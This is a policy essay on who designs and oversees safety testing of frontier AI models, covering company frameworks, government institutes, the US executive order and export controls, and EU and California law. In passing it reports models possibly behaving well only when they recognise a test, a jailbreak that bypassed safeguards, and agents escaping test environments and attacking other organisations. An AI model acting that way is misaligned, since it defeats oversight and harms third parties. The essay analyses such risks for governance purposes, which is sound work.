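The three frameworks above belong to some of the best-resourced developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers all twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The researchers, who worked at the research group SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

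Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that much of what is missing is already feasible.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
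| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: acceptable risk and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the widest gap between ordinary and best practice, and that gap is probably the easiest to close, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any scientific advance. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, with Anthropic at 75% and no other company above 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

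Analysis covers how much risk a company will accept and which results trigger action. Even the best practices combined score only 39% in this area. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

Stelling and colleagues also found little independent oversight. Before anyone runs a test, an outsider could check whether the tasks are hard enough and whether the testers plan to try hard enough. Anthropic's outside review goes further than most, but it starts after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. The reviewers get the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment. They can criticise a weak test and recommend a better one,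 but by then the models may already be in use.

The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Companies get credit for making a commitment regardless of how good it is, and another team might have scored the same sentences differently. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the work that supplied the benchmark, so SaferAI drafted its own test too. Anthropic's 34% is for the version of its policy that still contained the pause pledge.

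Even so, the main conclusion is persuasive. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks are better for a company's own planning than for letting outsiders hold it to account. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the crucial points make it hard to show that a company has broken its commitments.

### Why developers draft their own tests

Access is the biggest advantage developers have as test-writers. A developer can test a model while training it, use any elicitation method it likes, and examine versions that the public will never use. METR described three models that Anthropic had used internally but not released, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. An outsider without an invitation couldn't have tested them and might not have known they existed.

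Developers' expertise comes partly from access, because people who have spent months with a model know which tools help it and where it tends to get stuck. They can often tell whether the model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because the test was badly designed. But developers may still fail to use these advantages, as the elicitation methods missing from Anthropic's 2024 tests show.

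The speed of in-house testing is easier to demonstrate. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra within days of the tests and told the public the next morning. A body that had to consult on each change to its tests would take months.

The fourth argument is secrecy, because a bioweapons test could do harm if it leaked. Results can also be sensitive. Anthropic withheld some of METR's findings because they might help competitors speed up their work.

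This is a good reason to keep the number of people who see a test small, but it doesn't require all of them to be employees. METR read the private report, interviewed staff and kept Anthropic's secrets. It also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. METR could do all this only because Anthropic invited it in, but a law could change who controls access.

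A company can also use outsiders to check a test that it wrote itself. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for getting round its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders who compete for its rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with outsiders' results from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded itself, but outsiders produced the results it used for comparison.

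The four arguments support letting developers draft and run tasks, but they give much less support for letting developers choose the threshold, because knowing a model well doesn't show how much risk the public should bear. Anthropic accepts much of this. It writes in its policy that it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license.

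### Orders and promises

Set beside the Army's training rules and the NRC's operator examinations, the developers' frameworks look like this:

| | Derived training and examinations | Internally drafted evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of mandate | A statute, passed down through policies and regulations | The company's own decision |
| Power to amend | The authority that made the rule, or one above it | The company's executives and board |
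| Duty to comply | A legal duty, with penalties | A public promise, which some laws now reinforce |
| Proof of validity | Often weak, since a valid order can require a poor test | The company's own evidence, sometimes checked by outsiders it invites |
| Appeal | A waiver from the responsible office, or a change in the law | Staff can report breaches internally; outsiders can only criticise |
| Typical failure | More requirements than anyone can meet, and false reports that people met them | Vague thresholds, and rules that change when they become hard to keep |

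The comparison works quite well inside a company. An engineer whose manager orders a bioweapons test is in much the same position as a soldier sent to the rifle range, because someone higher up made the rule and refusing has consequences. Anthropic also has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, with a promise of protection from retaliation, which many soldiers in the War College interviews could have used.

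The parallel with the derived system does not hold at the top of an AI company. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, could not drop a refresher course on trafficking until Congress changed the law, while Dario Amodei needed only the approval of Anthropic's board to drop the company's pause pledge. The closest equivalent to a developer's framework in the derived system is the examination that a nuclear plant drafts for its own operators, but the plant must send its draft to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for approval.

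A framework still has some value, because employees, customers and legislators plan around what a company has promised, and the complaints about version 3.0 show that breaking a promise has consequences. But the company can decide to accept those consequences and rewrite its framework, whereas a soldier who finds a test inconvenient can't issue a new regulation.

The AI system has no counterpart in the derived system. Soldiers and reactor operators both take the tests and owe the duty. They can object, appeal, cheat and be punished for cheating. A model makes no promises and can't owe a fine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of part of the company's risk assessment, but Claude had no vote on the outcome.

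A model can still make a test misleading by behaving well only when it recognises that it is being tested. In the same report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The result would be something like the certificates that the platoon sergeant printed, a record of good results that doesn't match what happens in the field. The Army can discipline the sergeant to deter others, but an AI company has to build tests that the model can't recognise or learn to read what is going on inside it. Everyone else then has to decide whether to believe the company when it reports that it has succeeded.

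## Government bodies that test AI systems by agreement

Some government bodies test AI models themselves, which gives people an alternative to relying on the developer's word. The two best known are the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can order a developer to hand over a model, so both need the developer's agreement to get access to anything that isn't already public. During 2026 the US government added a secret benchmark, signed an accord with six companies and, in one case, used export controls that took two models off the market. These measures made it much harder to tell whether developers were still agreeing freely.

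### Two institutes that have to ask

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament gives it powers over AI developers. When the government set up AISI in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator or be responsible for companies' release decisions. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency in the US Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It can evaluate a model and give advice, but it can't stop a release.

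Developers let the institutes test unreleased models under agreements that each company negotiates separately. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one with the American institute in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden write that AISI's testing is also voluntary, but they see AISI as a more institutionalised part of government than anything in the American framework.

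Developers benefit from agreeing to government tests. OpenAI points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that no company can match. A company's own staff can't easily check whether its model gives away weapons secrets, because most of them lack the clearance to see those secrets.

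The institutes choose their own tasks, as AISI did when it built The Last Ones. But the developer influences the result, because it decides which version of the model to hand over, how early, and whether to switch off the safeguards. An institute that gets a model three days before launch can't try as hard to draw out its abilities as one that has it for a month.

AISI publishes many of its results and names the model tested, but the institutes and developers rarely publish the full terms of their agreements. So a reader who finds no report on a new model can't tell whether AISI never had access or had access and kept the results private.

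Neither institute can penalise a company that declines testing. Both institutes can still test whatever version the company sells, and they need nobody's permission to test a model that anyone can download. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI judged in May 2026 that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July it found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. The Chinese developers couldn't have refused these tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic have more control over what a government tester sees because they keep their models on their own servers.

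AISI was still testing models by agreement at the end of 2026, when it reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. CAISI's position had become more complicated because another part of the Commerce Department had begun restricting models and citing CAISI as the source of the government's assessments.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump created a second route for testing in the United States with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order tells federal agencies what to do and gives AI developers no new duties. Its section on advanced models mainly involves three bodies: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days, until 1 August,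 to do the following:

1. Build and maintain a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks.
2. Set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies share the work, but the NSA's director makes this decision after consulting CISA's director and White House officials.
3. Design a voluntary framework through which a developer can find out whether a model it is building has reached the threshold.
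4. Let the developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it.
5. Work with the developer to choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as running up to public release. If the government gets a model on 1 September, partners might get it on 1 October and the public later. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

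The order also says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for developing or releasing AI models. A developer could therefore build and release a model that exceeds the threshold without telling anyone. The government sets the test and judges the result, but reaching the threshold triggers only an invitation. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't count as a covered model.

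Levi and colleagues find no penalties in the order, but they warn that a company that declines to take part could be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or federal cybersecurity resources. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, adds that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once most of an industry has joined. A court might then treat a developer that skipped the framework much as the American court treated the tug owners without radios in 1932.

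The administration finalised the framework in August. A White House official confirmed this and said a meeting with industry would follow, but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The public therefore didn't yet know how hard the government's testers would try to draw out a model's abilities, what confidentiality terms developers would get, how the government would choose trusted partners, or whether a developer could contest a result. The benchmark is classified by design, but there is much less reason to keep the procedure secret.

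### Can a secret threshold be legitimate?

Publishing the NSA's tasks, like publishing a bioweapons test, could help attackers and let developers train their models on the tasks. Some of the tasks may involve unpatched flaws in real software.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but they apply much less to the threshold. The NRC makes nuclear plants keep their examination questions secure, but its manual of examination standards is public. The NSA could publish a description such as "takes over a small, undefended company network in at least half of its attempts" without revealing any tasks. A dishonest developer might then train its model to fall just below the threshold during tests. It could also try this with a secret threshold, but it would have to guess how badly the model needed to do.

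Secrecy makes it hard to find out whether the NSA is wrong. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the criteria will never go through notice and comment, the usual process in which a federal agency publishes a draft rule and the public can object. Suppose a developer's own tests show a model completing a network attack in two of ten attempts, and the NSA then tells the developer the model is covered. The developer can't tell whether the NSA used better tools, easier tasks or a lower threshold, or made an error in setting up the test. When AISI accidentally gave OpenAI's models too much access at the start of Zero Energy, outsiders could read about it and discount the result, but they would probably never hear of a similar mistake in a classified test.

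The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the NSA could explain its decision. But under its closing provisions, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that doesn't get an explanation can't use the order to demand one in court.

People could challenge a secret test without its being published. A developer's employees with security clearances could inspect the tasks, and Levi and colleagues already advise companies to consider getting clearances. A small panel from outside the NSA could run the benchmark on models whose abilities it already knew and publish the error rates. This would help meet the condition, from Raz's theory of authority, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. It might not satisfy a foreign developer, which has other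 reasons to hesitate to give its best model to an American intelligence agency.

The secret threshold seems tolerable as long as it leads only to an invitation, because a developer that thinks the NSA is wrong can decline. A secret threshold would be very hard to defend as grounds for a ban, because a company could lose a product, and its customers a service, without either being able to see the threshold.

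### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, published the next day. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the text states only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

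The Accord describes four layers of control inside and around each company. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates for these layers.

| Layer | Its job | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them out of systems they shouldn't enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
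| Internal team | Make sure the controls work, and fix them if they don't | Form it by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the team and the auditor | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January |

Each company hires its own auditor, and under the reported terms, no government agency has a say in the choice. The companies also write the standards. According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord has the signatories "meet regularly to establish standards", and the January deadline is for internal standards. The government has pressed for dates but hasn't said what the standards should contain.

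The auditor is also due a month before the standards, so a company will choose its auditor before anyone knows what the auditor has to check. The company can then find out how strict the auditor is likely to be while the standards are still unfinished. This could turn out well if the auditor pushes for tougher standards, but an auditor who wants to keep a new client has a reason not to push very hard.

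Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" about what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the deal. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. The question is still fair, because under the agreement the companies write the standards and hire the people who check them.

As Crowell & Moring describe it, the Accord doesn't specify a test, a failing result or a consequence. It requires someone to check that controls are "operating properly", which could mean almost anything until the standards exist. The companies may also be nervous about agreeing on demanding standards, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI developers of coordinating to slow development. A joint standard that delayed everyone's releases would be an obvious target for a similar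 suit, and Crowell & Moring warn that even regular meetings to set standards could raise antitrust concerns.

The Accord resembles the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, where the industry also helps write the standards. But the institute sends its own inspectors to every plant and grades every plant on the same scale. Six auditors working for six AI companies could each define "adequate" differently.

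### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. It has to report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, which is the day after the Accord's last deadline. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

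Clayton has described its role in stronger terms than the Accord suggests. On 17 October he said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and is requiring AI companies to deal with harms, according to MeriTalk (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and to prevent a recurrence. Clayton used the case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents.

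The Accord isn't a law, and the task force's assignment is to coordinate and recommend, not to enforce. But some of its leaders have legal powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies for deceptive practices, and might investigate one that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it. A company that gets a request from the task force may find it hard to tell whether the request comes from an adviser or from someone who could open an investigation.

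### When companies can't easily say no

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that deals like these may be voluntary in name only. It calls the problem "jawboning", meaning that officials get what they want from a company by threatening it instead of giving a legal order. Cato claims that the executive branch can take a model off the market without meeting any published criteria or explaining itself. A company invited to negotiate knows this and can't predict what will happen if it refuses, so its signature is poor evidence that it agreed freely. Cato also fears that a president could use the same power against a company whose model seemed "too woke".

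Its main example involves Anthropic. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company using his department's powers over exports. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the company's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

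A second letter on 26 June allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the government on standards, protocols and the release of the models, but the letter gave no details. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions that month. Anthropic made this commitment while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market, though it may well have been happy to work with the government on standards anyway.

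#### The government's reasons

The government believed it had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in an Anthropic model. Emil Michael says that Anthropic refused to pull back the model after the government found the jailbreak, and that export controls followed within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

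Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and that assessing models is CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call".

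There is a serious case for acting this quickly. With its safeguards bypassed, the model could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. If those reports were right, attackers could have done a great deal of damage in the months it would take to issue an ordinary rule.

#### Where Cato is right

Cato overstates some of its case. It says that no specific statute binds the executive here and that a company cannot go to court. But Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The courts may still offer little protection, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies.

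It is also doubtful that the laws Lutnick cited allow what he did. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown write that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A user who asks the model a question receives an answer but not the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers. That is a real problem, but according to the same essay, existing export rules favour the view that access is not an export.

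In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process the act requires. Kessler later told the House committee that this kind of letter didn't need an interagency review.

Cato's complaint about missing criteria is much stronger. In its letter, Commerce named no threshold that the models had crossed. It didn't publish the letter, which became public because Bloomberg obtained it. At the time, Anthropic was in a separate legal fight with the government over its refusal to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Commerce may have been thinking only about cyberattacks, but it hadn't set out criteria beforehand, so outsiders had no good way to tell a safety measure from retaliation.

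The voluntary testing framework didn't exist yet at the time of the June letter, so the letter did not punish Anthropic for refusing to join it. Kessler connected the two later, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the June order. In October Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* presents this as a vow to use them against companies that don't cooperate.

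A developer that refuses might miss out on a government contract, which the government was largely free to give to someone else, or it might lose foreign business that it already had and was conducting lawfully. The order's text threatens neither, but Kessler's answer threatens the loss of foreign business, and since then it has been hard to describe the framework as fully voluntary for developers of the strongest cyber models.

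Another developer had already said on 26 June that it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step". The government had just taken a rival's models off the market, which may have influenced the company's decision, though it might have agreed anyway.

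Even so, not every agreement with a government tester is suspect. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs with the American institute almost two years before the June letter, and developers have their own reasons to want the help. But if Commerce, CAISI's parent department, can use what CAISI learns from a developer to support an export ban, the developer has a reason to show CAISI less. AISI's voluntary model was supposed to avoid this problem. CAISI should still be free to warn colleagues about a dangerous model, but Commerce could reduce the problem by publishing in advance what kind of finding would lead to restrictions and how a company could get them lifted.

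On the day of the letter, Anthropic said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It instead got its models back through about two and a half weeks of private negotiation. By comparison, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in 1987, it acted as the plant's licensing authority, and the owner filed a written plan for reopening it. Kessler told the committee that he expected the government to write more rules on releasing models, although he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

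## Laws that require tests, and who writes the details

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic named no threshold that the company's models had crossed. A statute can avoid that problem because developers can read it before anyone enforces it. Since 2024, the EU, South Korea and three American states have passed laws that affect how developers test their most advanced models. But legislators can't design hacking exercises, and any exercise they named would soon be out of date. So they usually tell developers to test and leave the methods to a group of experts, a standards committee, a regulator or, quite often, the developers themselves.

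### Europe's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to do harm across the EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider (usually the developer) to evaluate such a model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which means attacking its own model to look for weaknesses.

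Those standardised protocols didn't exist when the Act passed. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a 2024 working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues observed that no standards governed such evaluations. Rephrasing a benchmark's questions could change the results substantially, and scores on one benchmark were noisy over ten runs of the same test. Paskov and colleagues wanted the EU to set up a group of independent researchers to write standards and keep revising them, because a rigid standard in such a young field could do harm.

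The first details came from a Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, chose the experts, and more than a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups contributed to the drafts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

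Signing is voluntary, but a provider that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55 until a harmonised standard (an officially recognised technical standard) is available. A provider that follows neither the Code nor such a standard has to convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its own framework in 2025, but as a signatory it has still promised to assess manipulation in Europe. Under the Code, testers should also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out a model's abilities.

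But the Code doesn't supply the tasks or the thresholds. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and records both in a framework that it sends to the AI Office. A developer that sets a lax threshold will therefore pass its own test unless the AI Office objects.

The distinction between the Code and the law is already becoming less clear. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That requirement appears in the Code but not in Article 55, and the Code makes exceptions for a model no riskier than one already assessed and for a developer that searches properly and finds nobody qualified. If Virkkunen's reading prevails, this part of the voluntary,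 expert-written Code will in effect bind Meta, which declined to sign it.

### How a private committee's text becomes law

Harmonised standards are supposed to take over from the Code eventually. A private organisation writes them, and they gain legal effect in four steps:

1. The Commission asks a European standards organisation for a standard that spells out a legal requirement.
2. A committee drafts it, and national standards bodies vote on it.
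3. The Commission checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. The law then presumes that anyone who follows the standard meets the requirement it covers.

A company may use another method, but then it has to prove that the method is good enough, so following the standard is usually safer. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The committee began with standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than tests for the most capable general-purpose models.

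In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard was part of EU law and that the court could therefore interpret it. A private body had written the standard, but the court relied on the fact that the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference. The standard covered crushed rock used under a youth centre in Dublin, and the builder had sued the rock's supplier after the building cracked. The court added that in a private contract dispute, a judge wasn't limited to the standard's own methods of proving whether the rock was good enough.

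National standards bodies sell the texts of standards and claim copyright in them, even when the standards are part of the law. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws online, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires.

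This ruling would create a problem if an AI standard contained a complete bioweapons exercise, because anyone could ask to read it. EU rules on access to documents have an exception for public security, but secret legal requirements would be hard to reconcile with the court's reasoning. A committee would therefore probably describe how to build and run a good test but leave out the tasks, and someone else would again have to write them.

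The makeup of the committees is also disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, some with EU funding, but they can't vote. Companies' expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk the public should bear, though they can fairly say that they employ the people who understand the systems and that few charities can afford to send someone to meetings for years.

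The EU has dealt with part of this problem. In 2022 it changed the law so that only national standards bodies take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. The change was aimed mainly at ETSI, the telecoms standards organisation, where companies vote directly. The AI Act's Advisory Forum also has more balanced leadership. In November its members elected one co-chair from a civil-liberties organisation and one from an AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the Forum only gives the Commission technical advice, while the standards committee writes the standards.

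### Testing by order of the Commission

The Commission doesn't have to rely on a developer's own results. It can demand documents under Article 91. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the documents don't show whether the provider complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives.

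The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical details. The Commission can demand any level of access the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it. It can also make the provider switch off any logs that would record what the testers did. Otherwise, the provider could read the testers' prompts and train its next model on them. AISI has to negotiate with developers for both the access and the limits on logging.

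The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with any AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider cannot choose the expert but can object to one in writing.

If an evaluation raises serious concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require stronger safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

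Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider can also see the evidence, although some of it only through outside lawyers and experts. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only if it has found an apparent breach of the Act. These rules are much closer to the process that Anthropic wanted from the American government in June.

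None of these rules specifies what test result would show that a model is too dangerous, so the AI Office would have to choose the tasks and the threshold case by case. The Office would then set, run and judge the test, and the Commission, its parent body, would decide the consequence. A developer does all four of these things under its own framework. The main difference is that the Court of Justice can review the Commission's actions.

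### What the EU has used so far

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those with the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

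The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer in which agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. It sent both companies more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

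*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. One Commission official argues that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the EU can require developers to test for dangerous abilities but has little power over how safely they run those tests before release.

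In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information". So in its most prominent case, the Commission had not yet tested or restricted a model or fined anyone. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the Commission may be more cautious because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

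### California holds developers to their own words

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, leaves much more to the developer. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must write, publish and follow a framework that explains which thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new model.

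SB 53 doesn't name a test that a model has to pass, but the state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about risk. The attorney general enforces the penalties (Governor of California, 2025). The limit is $1 million per violation (FPF, *California’s SB 53*), which is less than half an hour of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much stricter. According to FPF, it would have required safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training could begin, as well as yearly independent audits. Repeat violations could have brought fines of up to 30% of the cost of a model's computing power.

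Because the law holds developers to their own frameworks, specific promises are easier to break than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model, and another promises to "consider appropriate testing". The first breaks the law if it releases a single model without that testing, while the second probably complies even if it never consults a biologist. A cautious lawyer would advise both to write vague frameworks, and developers' frameworks were already vague before the law existed. The law also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

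There is a serious argument for accepting these drawbacks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report with 12 co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their own precautions and publish the reasons, while the government checks their claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, both of which have a stake in the law.

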